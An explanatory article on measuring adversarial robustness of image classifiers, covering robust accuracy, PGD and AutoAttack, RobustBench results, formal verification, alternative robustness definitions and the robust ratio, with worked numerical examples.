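# What robust accuracy leaves out, and the measures of stability that complement it

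## What robust accuracy measures and how it is computed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Neural networks classify ordinary pictures very well, but someone who knows the network can change a photograph's pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network's answer changes from "horse" to "truck". These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount.

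Robust accuracy can be zero even when ordinary accuracy is high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images and 0.0% of attacked ones.

### From a picture to a label

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on) with 10,000 pictures for testing. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. From them the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into output probabilities that sum to one (K is the number of classes):

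p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. A prediction is correct if it matches the label in the test set, and clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unmodified images.

Take a network with only three classes that gives a picture the logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
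|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

Confidence is the output probability of the predicted class, here 0.665. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes, so cat has a margin of 1 in logits, or 0.42 in probabilities. If the picture shows a dog, the true class has a margin of −1 in logits. A negative margin for the true class always means a wrong answer. The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Confidence rises to 0.867 in one column and falls to 0.506 in the other, but the label stays "cat" in both.

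Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. A classifier that labels 100 pictures with 80% confidence each and gets 80 right is well calibrated on those pictures. If it gets 95 right, it is underconfident. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) found in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that robust networks are markedly underconfident. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reported in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that robust networks typically have 60–70% confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have 95% or more.

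### What counts as robust

A perturbation is a change to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is a list of 3,072 small numbers, one to add to each colour value. A norm measures how large the whole list is. The maximum norm is the largest number in the list, ignoring signs, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, the perturbation (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) has a maximum norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.037. The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker may use.

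Evaluations on CIFAR-10 usually use the maximum norm with ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

For n test pictures x_i with true labels y_i, the definition is:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × the number of pictures for which the predicted label of x_i + δ equals y_i for every perturbation δ with norm(δ) ≤ ε

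Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the network to label a picture correctly under every perturbation within the limit. A single harmful perturbation removes the picture from the count, however rare such perturbations are. In terms of margins, the true class must keep a positive margin at every point the attacker can reach. Pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack do not count either, because the attacker may leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. Each picture contributes a one or a zero, whether its label survived easily or barely, so the figure can hide differences between models.

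A robust accuracy figure also means little without its norm and ε. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a network with a clean accuracy of 95.13% and a robust accuracy of 91.74% at ε = 2/255 and 72.03% at ε = 8/255.

### Why nobody computes the exact value

Even if the attacker could move each colour value only in whole steps, there would be 17 options per value and 17^3072 versions of a single picture, a number with almost 3,800 digits and far too many to try. Other methods analyse the whole region at once, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm handles every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

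Verification tools attempt the proof, though Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the task as an open problem. In their competition, a tool receives a network, a property (for instance, that one picture keeps its label up to some ε) and a time limit. The tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. The organisers cap each set of tasks at six hours, enough for 100 pictures at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, the CIFAR-10 test set would take 25 days, and many pictures might still end without a verdict.

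Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, because pictures without a proof may still be robust. The bound can be tight for a network trained with verification in mind. One such network on RobustBench, a small one with five layers, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and classifies 32.64% of the test pictures correctly under attack, which leaves only 40 pictures in 10,000 in doubt. However, its clean accuracy is just 44.73%. For networks without such training, the proven figure is often far below the true robust accuracy, so the leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under attack.

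### How an attack searches

An attack does not check every perturbation; it looks for one that works. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse, and the common choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the output probability of the true class. With p_y at 0.665 the loss is 0.41. If the attack pushes p_y down to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.20. The gradient of the loss gives the direction, for each of the 3,072 values, in which a small change would raise the loss, and the attack repeats the step

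δ_new = proj(δ_old + α × sign(gradient))

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a random perturbation within the limit and, in training, uses a step size α of 2/255. Each step moves every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and the projection, "proj", reduces any change larger than 8/255 to that limit. A value that starts unchanged and keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The paper uses ten steps per picture in training and 40 in many of its tests.

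Because the search is local, it can stall where no small step raises the loss, even if a harmful perturbation exists elsewhere within the limit. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the network is robust on a picture, whereas a successful one shows that it isn't, since anyone can run the network on the perturbed version and check the label. This makes the share of pictures that survive an attack an upper bound on robust accuracy, which further attacks can lower but not raise.

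The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network by Pang and colleagues that still labelled 89.48% of the pictures correctly under a gradient attack using the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under the same kind of attack with a different loss. One known cause of such failures is extreme confidence in the network's predictions, which can shrink the gradient to zero so that it no longer guides the attack.

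### AutoAttack and RobustBench

As a remedy, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from logit differences that is unaffected by temperature. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so it still works where they are useless.

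A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Pooling the attacks matters because they succeed on partly different pictures. A 2019 network by Wang and Zhang classified 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of pictures correctly under the four attacks separately, but only 29.35% under all four together. Wang and Zhang had reported 58.6%. The difference is usually smaller on adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues say their 40-step PGD test gives an accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does, and they use it where AutoAttack would take too much compute.

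RobustBench runs AutoAttack on the networks it lists, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. The entry rules exclude networks with zero gradients, networks with random outputs and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Wang (2026) faced this problem in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. The defence in that paper contains a discrete choice, so small changes to the input can produce jumps, and Wang had to design a separate attack through substitute networks to get a believable robust accuracy figure.

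Competitive entries rely on adversarial training, in which an attack such as PGD perturbs the training images at each step and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

The table shows some of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. MeanSparse modifies the top-ranked network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The stable neural ODE is a 2021 design that includes a differential equation. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved.

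| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (ranked second) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| PGD-based adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Which network ranks best depends on the results column used for ranking. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses only AutoAttack and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust, although a tailored attack has since lowered its robust accuracy by two percentage points. The averages for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in that survey are far lower than MeanSparse's figures, at 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

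A few results that are not on the leaderboard are slightly higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reported 74.32% under AutoAttack with a network that adds random noise to its input, which the leaderboard's rules don't allow. The network's accuracy fell to 73.00% against a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise.

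The best robust accuracy figures are about 73–75%, and the realistic ceiling is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted a plateau near 90%. In their small study, people also reached only about 90% on attacked pictures, because roughly one picture in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the true label, which is not always true at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

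### Why it became the standard measure

Robust accuracy depends on whether predictions are correct, while a pure measure of stability does not. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable under any perturbation, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because a tenth of the test images show cats.

Robust accuracy also gives one number on a common scale, provided that everyone uses the same test images, norm and ε. The rise from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024 is therefore easy to read as progress. Such comparisons were unreliable before the leaderboard, because authors chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 networks and thirty points for eight.

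That record looks bad for the published numbers, but it also shows a strength of the measure, since anyone with a better attack can refute an inflated robust accuracy. One warning sign of inflation appeared on a network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did better than the gradient-based attacks. An attacker with more information should do at least as well. Croce and colleagues suspected that the gradients were misleading, so they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, which lowered the measured robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

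## Why two models with equal robust accuracy can behave differently

Robust accuracy would be a summary even if a perfect attack could measure it exactly. A network assigns output probabilities to every point the attacker can reach around each test picture. To reduce these to one percentage, an evaluator keeps only the predicted labels, sets a single limit ε on perturbation size, counts only the worst perturbation within that limit, and averages over all pictures. Two networks can differ in anything these steps discard and still get the same percentage.

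### Probabilities become a label

Two example models, A and B, sort pictures into two classes. Both give the true class a probability of 0.95 on each of four unaltered pictures. The table shows how far the worst perturbation within ε lowers that probability.

| Picture | Clean, both models | A under attack | B under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
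| 4 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With two classes, the label is correct as long as the true class's probability stays above 0.5. Both models still label three of the four pictures correctly, so both have a robust accuracy of 3/4. But on those three pictures, the true class's probability falls by at most 0.05 for A and at least 0.35 for B. Over all four, the average drop is 0.16 for A and 0.43 for B. Measures such as the robust ratio count the pictures on which the drop stays within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the count is three for A and zero for B. Temperature can't explain the gap, because rescaling either model's logits would also move its clean probability away from 0.95.

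Whether the gap matters depends on who uses the probabilities. Suppose a hospital refers a case to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 0.8. Under attack, A still handles the first three pictures correctly and refers only the fourth, which it misclassifies with a confidence of 0.60. B refers all four. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) mention this kind of medical referral in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, along with credit lending, where a lender may price a loan using the estimated risk of default.

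They also attacked confidence directly, by searching within ε for the perturbation that most lowers or most raises the probability of a chosen class. They allowed only perturbations that keep the predicted label, so accuracy cannot change. To measure the damage, they grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The table gives this calibration error in percentage points for attacks on the confidence of the predicted class, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

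| Network | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.06 | 11.87 | 5.19 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.69 | 25.59 | 11.92 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.70 | 25.17 | 23.72 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.03 | 13.54 | 0.91 |

An attacker who knows the true labels can do more damage by lowering the probability of the true class, which makes correct answers less confident and can make wrong answers more confident. On the ordinary ImageNet network, this attack raised the calibration error from 3.70 to 47.23 without changing any predicted label. The adversarially trained networks changed much less. Raising their confidence improved their calibration, which fits the finding that robust networks tend to be underconfident. Adversarial training seems to protect confidence scores from these attacks to some extent, but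 robust accuracy doesn't measure how much.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) imposes the same constraint, that the predicted label must stay the same while the confidence changes. Mathematical guarantees have the same gap. In *CalCErt*, a study of medical image classifiers, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out that existing guarantees apply almost exclusively to the predicted class, so a model with a guaranteed label may still become badly over- or underconfident.

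Real networks can have nearly equal robust accuracy but different margins. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. For perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm, one by Rebuffi and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 78.80% and one by Augustin and colleagues has 78.79%, a difference of one picture out of the 10,000 in the test set. To score each network, Shah and colleagues mapped each logit to a value between 0 and 1, took the margin of the true class (counting negative margins as zero), multiplied it by about 1.25 and averaged the results. The Rebuffi network scored 0.352 and the Augustin network 0.526.

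Part of that difference comes from the scale of the logits. When Shah and colleagues divided all logits by 2.7, the scores became 0.255 and 0.330. The comparison shows that networks with equal robust accuracy can have different margins. It doesn't show how either network's probabilities change under attack, because the scores come from unattacked pictures, which an image generator produced.

### All perturbation sizes become one ε

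With ε fixed at 8/255, a picture counts as a failure whether its label changes at 0.5/255 or at 7.5/255, and as a success whether its label changes at 8.5/255 or at 30/255. The network by Huang and colleagues lost about a fifth of the test pictures between 2/255 and 8/255. The figure at 8/255 alone doesn't show whether most of them failed near the bottom of that range or near the top.

One remedy is to measure the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each input. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) averages this size over the data and calls the result class stability. Another is to plot robust accuracy against the perturbation size ε. The curves of two networks can cross, so which network is better can depend on ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how researchers test attacks, uses these curves because some earlier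 papers reported a success rate at a fixed ε and others a median perturbation size, which made their results hard to compare. It also warns that the area under the curve depends on a network's clean accuracy, so comparing areas is unfair when the networks' clean accuracies differ.

### All perturbations become the worst one

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify it, whether such perturbations fill half of the allowed region or a billionth of it. If two models fail on the same image, one might therefore misclassify half of its noisy versions, and the other only those with noise computed to fool it.

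Harmful perturbations take little computation to find, but random perturbations are rarely harmful unless they are large, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees. A security engineer is right to look at the worst case, since an attacker will search for it. An engineer worried about dust on a lens would learn more from probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged.

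### All pictures become an average

Two networks that each have 78.8% robust accuracy may be robust on different pictures. The Rebuffi and Augustin networks could both be robust on the same 57.6% of the test pictures, with only one of them robust on each remaining picture. The overlap is probably much larger in practice, because some pictures are hard for most networks, but it can't be calculated from the two percentages alone. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes the same problem for ordinary accuracy. It found that models with nearly equal performance at predicting whether a person will reoffend can give the same person conflicting predictions.

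In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust ImageNet networks and, for each of the six pairs, searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks would confidently put in different classes. They found such pictures for every pair, including two networks with similar robust accuracies of 60.1% and 62.3% at ε = 4/255. Sixty people then chose between the two classes on a total of 1,008 pictures.

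Reznik and colleagues built pictures to make pairs of networks disagree, then compared the networks' answers with people's. Each network agreed with individual people 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time. An average near 50% follows from the design, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one of them matches each human answer. Individual networks could still have differed, but the least robust of the four agreed with people about as often as the others, even though its robust accuracy was 42.2%, twenty points below the best. Because the pictures were designed to cause disagreement, these results don't measure how often robust networks disagree on ordinary photographs.

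A network's score on one class can also be far below its overall score. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks that Shah and colleagues examined. On cats, the Rebuffi network scored 0.144 and the Augustin network 0.335, a wider gap than the one between their overall scores. Two of the five ImageNet networks in the study scored 0.000 on at least one class, although their overall scores were positive. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work by Benz and colleagues, in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

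### Four definitions of robustness

Robust accuracy uses one definition of a network's robustness at a picture. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares it with three others and works out how the four are related. In the table, x̂ is the original picture, y its true class, f(x) the list of outputs for a picture x, and f_y(x) the output for the true class. Each requirement must hold for every x with norm(x − x̂) ≤ ε.

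| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the largest output in f(x) is f_y(x) |
| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x) > η |
| Standard robustness | distance(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ b |
| Lipschitz robustness | distance(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ L × norm(x − x̂) |

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures with classification robustness, which requires the true class to have the largest output. Strong classification robustness instead requires the true class to have an output above η, which Casadio and colleagues set to 0.52. A network can't learn directly from picking the largest output because that step has no useful gradient, so the threshold is used to provide one.

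Standard robustness limits how far the outputs may move. If the outputs are probabilities and the distance is the largest change in any of them, the bound b is the most that any probability may change. Lipschitz robustness makes the limit proportional to the size of the perturbation, so a tiny change in the picture can cause only a tiny change in the outputs.

Neither requirement uses the true class y. Both compare the network's output with its own answer on the original picture, so a network that is stable but wrong passes. Casadio and colleagues prefer this for training, because a network that is robust around a wrong answer should lose points for accuracy, not robustness. Leaving out y also lets the two requirements apply to networks without classes. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a controller that shifts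 the centre of mass of a small simulated glider. Its output is a number, so there is no label to preserve. They trained one controller for Lipschitz robustness, but their verification software could only check a form of standard robustness. For perturbations up to 0.001 and an output bound of 0.01, the software proved this property at 23.9% of data points for that controller and 17.0% for an ordinary one.

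### Which property implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the outputs move by at most L times the perturbation, and the perturbation is at most ε, then the outputs move by at most L × ε. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, they move by at most 1. The reverse fails because standard robustness allows any movement up to b, even when the perturbation is tiny. For example, an output that jumps by 0.04 when the picture changes by 0.0001 satisfies a bound of b = 0.05, but L would have to be at least 400.

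Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is at least 0.5. When the true class has more than half the probability, no other class can have as much. With η = 0.35 the implication can fail, since the true class might have 0.40 and another class 0.45. The reverse implication fails with many classes because the true class can have the highest probability with only 0.30 if the other nine share the remaining 0.70. In the four-picture example, model A would meet a threshold of η = 0.8 on three pictures and model B on none, although their robust accuracy is equal.

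Standard robustness and classification robustness are incomparable, which means that neither implies the other. Casadio and colleagues explain this with two handwritten digits, both of which a network reads correctly as a 7. On the clear one, the network gives the 7 a probability of 85%. A fall to 83% satisfies both properties, and a fall to 45%, with the label changing to 9, violates both. On the ambiguous digit, where the 7 starts at 51%, the properties come apart:

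| Change in the probability of 7 | Label | Classification robustness | Standard robustness (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 91% | stays 7 | holds | fails |
| 51% to 49% | becomes 9 | fails | holds |

The bound of 0.1 is only an example, and any value from 0.02 up to just under 0.4 gives the same result. Casadio and colleagues think classification robustness is wrong in both cases. It accepts the jump to 91%, although a little noise should not make a network far more certain about an unclear digit, and it rejects the flip at 49%, although a change of two percentage points is minor. Their view is easier to accept for the jump, because the flip is harmless only if someone reads the probabilities and sees that the network was undecided all along.

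The conflict disappears when the network starts with a large enough margin. If no probability moves by more than b, the gap between two classes can shrink by at most 2b, so a margin above 2b guarantees the label. With b = 0.1, a 7 that starts at 85% can't lose to a 9 that starts at 15% or less. Brau and colleagues give a general version of this rule for a network whose Lipschitz constant L is known, meaning that L bounds the change in its outputs everywhere. The predicted label cannot change within a radius of

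radius = (margin of the predicted class) / (L × 2^(1/q))

where q depends on the norm. For the maximum norm q is 1, which makes the denominator 2L. With L = 10, a margin of 0.8 guarantees the label up to 0.04, a little beyond 8/255, while a margin of 0.2 guarantees it only up to 0.01. Standard network layers usually have such a constant, but simple estimates of it tend to be far too high, which makes the guaranteed radius very small.

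Incomparable properties can still be equally hard to prove. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness are all co-NP-complete for ReLU networks when perturbations are measured in the maximum norm, so proving any of them is hard for the same kind of reason as calculating robust accuracy exactly.

Wurm also showed that a tool for classification robustness can check standard robustness, using a network that contains two copies of the original. One copy's input is fixed at x̂, and the other takes the perturbed picture x. The new network outputs every difference between the two copies' outputs, in both directions, plus a constant equal to b. The constant is the largest output at every allowed x exactly when none of the original network's outputs moves by more than b. Proving a bound on the outputs instead of a fixed label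 therefore doesn't avoid the worst-case difficulty of a proof.

A designer may want standard or Lipschitz robustness around every possible input, but classification robustness can't hold everywhere. The regions of two classes have to meet somewhere, and a small perturbation will change the label of a picture next to the border. Wurm describes a contrived exception in which the two classes tie across a whole strip between their regions, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Evaluators who use robust accuracy avoid the problem by testing only around given pictures, which they assume lie far enough from any border.

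### Proof, attack and random sampling

After choosing a property, an evaluator still has to choose how to check it. Casadio and colleagues define three measures, and any of the four properties can take the place of P:

- Constraint satisfaction is the share of pictures for which P holds at every x within ε. It requires a proof.
- Constraint security is the share of pictures for which P holds at the perturbed picture that an attack such as PGD returns.
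- Constraint accuracy is the average, over all pictures, of the share of n randomly drawn x within ε for which P holds.

A network can be tested for four properties, each by proof, attack or random sampling, which gives twelve possible figures. RobustBench's accuracy under AutoAttack is one of them, and it measures classification robustness by attack. Constraint satisfaction, the measure based on proof, can't exceed either of the other two because a proof covers every x. The attack and sampling measures have no fixed order, because an attack usually finds violations that random sampling misses but can also get stuck where a random draw would have found one.

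Using random sampling, Casadio and colleagues measured a constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness. They call these results deceptively high and therefore left the tests out of their detailed comparison. The figures describe what a user would encounter under uniformly random noise of that size, but they are nearly useless as evidence of robustness against an attacker.

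### What the verifier could prove

Casadio and colleagues ran the proofs with Marabou, a verification tool, on 200 test pictures from each of two datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the other dataset is a reduced version of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Both have ten classes. On each dataset they trained one ordinary small network and three more with an extra penalty, each for violating a different property (strong classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness). The settings were ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, η = 0.52, b = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which Marabou proved each property.

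| Dataset and property proved | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
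| Traffic signs, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two middle columns for Fashion-MNIST give a real example of two networks like models A and B. Both networks provably kept the label on 2.0% of the pictures, but the one trained for strong classification met the output bound on 1.0% and the one trained for standard robustness on 65.8%. The equal label scores are weak evidence, since 2.0% of 200 pictures is only four. (65.8% of 200 is not a whole number, so that figure must rest on a slightly different count.) The difference between 1.0% and 65.8% is far too large for chance. The traffic signs show the same pattern, where the two networks scored 1.0% and 3.0% for the label, and 0.0% and 24.0% for the output bound.

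Training for Lipschitz robustness worked best on every property that Marabou could prove, even though no network achieved Lipschitz robustness on any image. The settings partly explain this. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allowed the outputs to change by at most 1, whereas the test for standard robustness allowed them to change by up to 10, so a network could fail the first test by a wide margin and still pass the second.

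The networks were also tiny, with one hidden layer of 30 units, because larger ones would have been too slow to verify. Their outputs were not probabilities, because Marabou couldn't handle the softmax. Casadio and colleagues instead clamped each raw score to the range from −100 to 100. If these scores went through a softmax, raising one of them by 10 could lift its class from a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.69. The 65.8% therefore concerns raw scores, not stable confidence in the sense of the four-picture example. Clamping also removes the link between the two classification properties, because a true class with a score above 0.52 can lose to a class with a score of 5. This may be one reason training for strong classification robustness hardly improved on ordinary training.

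Casadio and colleagues used networks with 100 hidden units for tests with attacks, which require much less computation than proofs. Training for strong classification robustness again did little against attacks on standard robustness. Adversarial training protected best overall against attacks on both properties, followed by training for Lipschitz robustness, but it reduced clean accuracy from 92.4% to 83.5% on the traffic signs and from 88.2% to 85.1% on Fashion-MNIST. So one training method can improve both kinds of robustness, even though neither logically implies the other.

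### When only the decision counts

Many systems use only the label. A machine that sorts letters by postcode puts an envelope in the same tray whether the network reads a 7 with a confidence of 0.52 or 0.93. For such a machine, models A and B are equally good on the four pictures at this ε. Standard robustness would be the wrong test because it counts a fall in confidence from 51% to 49% as stable, even though that fall sends the letter to the wrong town.

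Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification properties where possible, because an image near the border between two classes perhaps should change its label. But they grant that most datasets give each image a single label and that the images usually lie away from the borders. They also rate classification robustness as the easiest of the four properties to interpret, because it has no second parameter, while standard robustness needs a justified value for b. L is harder still to interpret. If L is 2, for example, probabilities can change by at most twice the distance between two images, and it is unclear what that would mean.

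Von Berg and colleagues object more fundamentally to measuring scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times larger without changing any label, so the constant alone is a poor guide to where the borders between classes lie. This is a strong argument against comparing networks by their Lipschitz constants. The argument doesn't apply to the radius in the rule from Brau and colleagues, because the margin also becomes ten times larger and the two factors cancel out.

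Even for the sorting machine, the case for robust accuracy justifies only the first reduction. The machine's operator still has reason to care whether labels fail at a perturbation of 1/255 or 7/255, how often ordinary dirt on an envelope causes a misreading, and whether the errors fall mostly on one digit. The von Berg measure of class stability addresses the question of perturbation size without using probabilities, since it needs only the distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label.

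## The robust ratio: how many inputs keep their probability within a tolerance

Standard robustness is a yes-or-no property of a single input, but comparing models requires a figure for a whole test set. Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, proposed the robust ratio, which is the share of inputs whose output probability changes by at most a tolerance b under perturbations up to ε.

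### From a logical formula to a percentage

The condition comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software mathematically. Bensalem, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation*, presented MLS², a language for stating the properties a learning system should have, such as robustness, fairness and resistance to poisoned training data. Huang, in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the robustness formula. It requires that, whenever the model makes predictions, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most c changes the probability of the predicted class by more than ε_rob. There, ε belongs to the output. Lyu and colleagues use ε for the perturbation size and b for the output bound, so their condition for a picture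 x is

|p(x + δ) − p(x)| ≤ b for every perturbation δ with norm(δ) ≤ ε

where p is the output probability of the predicted class and the norm is Euclidean. For N test pictures,

robust ratio at b = (1/N) × the number of pictures that meet the condition

The ratio tracks the probability of only one class, while standard robustness, in both *CheckINN* (2022) and the comparison by Casadio and colleagues, limits the change in the whole list of outputs. This difference can matter when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because one probability then rises by as much as the other falls. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.25 for frog, and an attack changes them to 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02. The probability of cat has changed by only 0.08, so the picture counts as stable at b = 0.1, even though the label is now "dog" and the probability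 of dog has risen by 0.31.

The definition is also slightly ambiguous here, because Lyu and colleagues use the same symbol in their formula for robust accuracy to mean the label predicted after the perturbation. If the robust ratio tracks the probability of that label, which is dog, the picture fails. An evaluator with many classes can avoid both problems by measuring the largest change in probability across all classes.

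*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) had already used the name "robust ratio" for a different measure. That measure takes the gap between an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy and a robust classifier's accuracy under attack, and divides it by the accuracy the ordinary classifier loses under attack. It doesn't use output probabilities or a tolerance.

### Computing it for four pictures

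In practice the evaluator replaces "every perturbation" with the output of an attack:

1. Run the network on the unaltered picture and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Attack the picture within ε and record the new probability of the same class.
3. Subtract one from the other and ignore the sign. This is the shift.
4. Count the picture as stable if the shift is at most b.
5. Divide the number of stable pictures by the number of pictures.

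For models A and B from the four-picture example, both of which start at 0.95 on every picture, step 3 gives these shifts:

| Picture | Shift of A | Shift of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The robust ratio then depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance b | Robust ratio of A | Robust ratio of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
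| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

The gap at b = 0.1 disappears at b = 0.45, where both ratios equal the robust accuracy of 3/4. Both models start at 0.95, so they lose the right label only after a drop of more than 0.45. A tolerance of 0.45 therefore counts the same inputs as robust accuracy. On real data the clean probabilities vary from picture to picture, so no single tolerance reproduces robust accuracy exactly.

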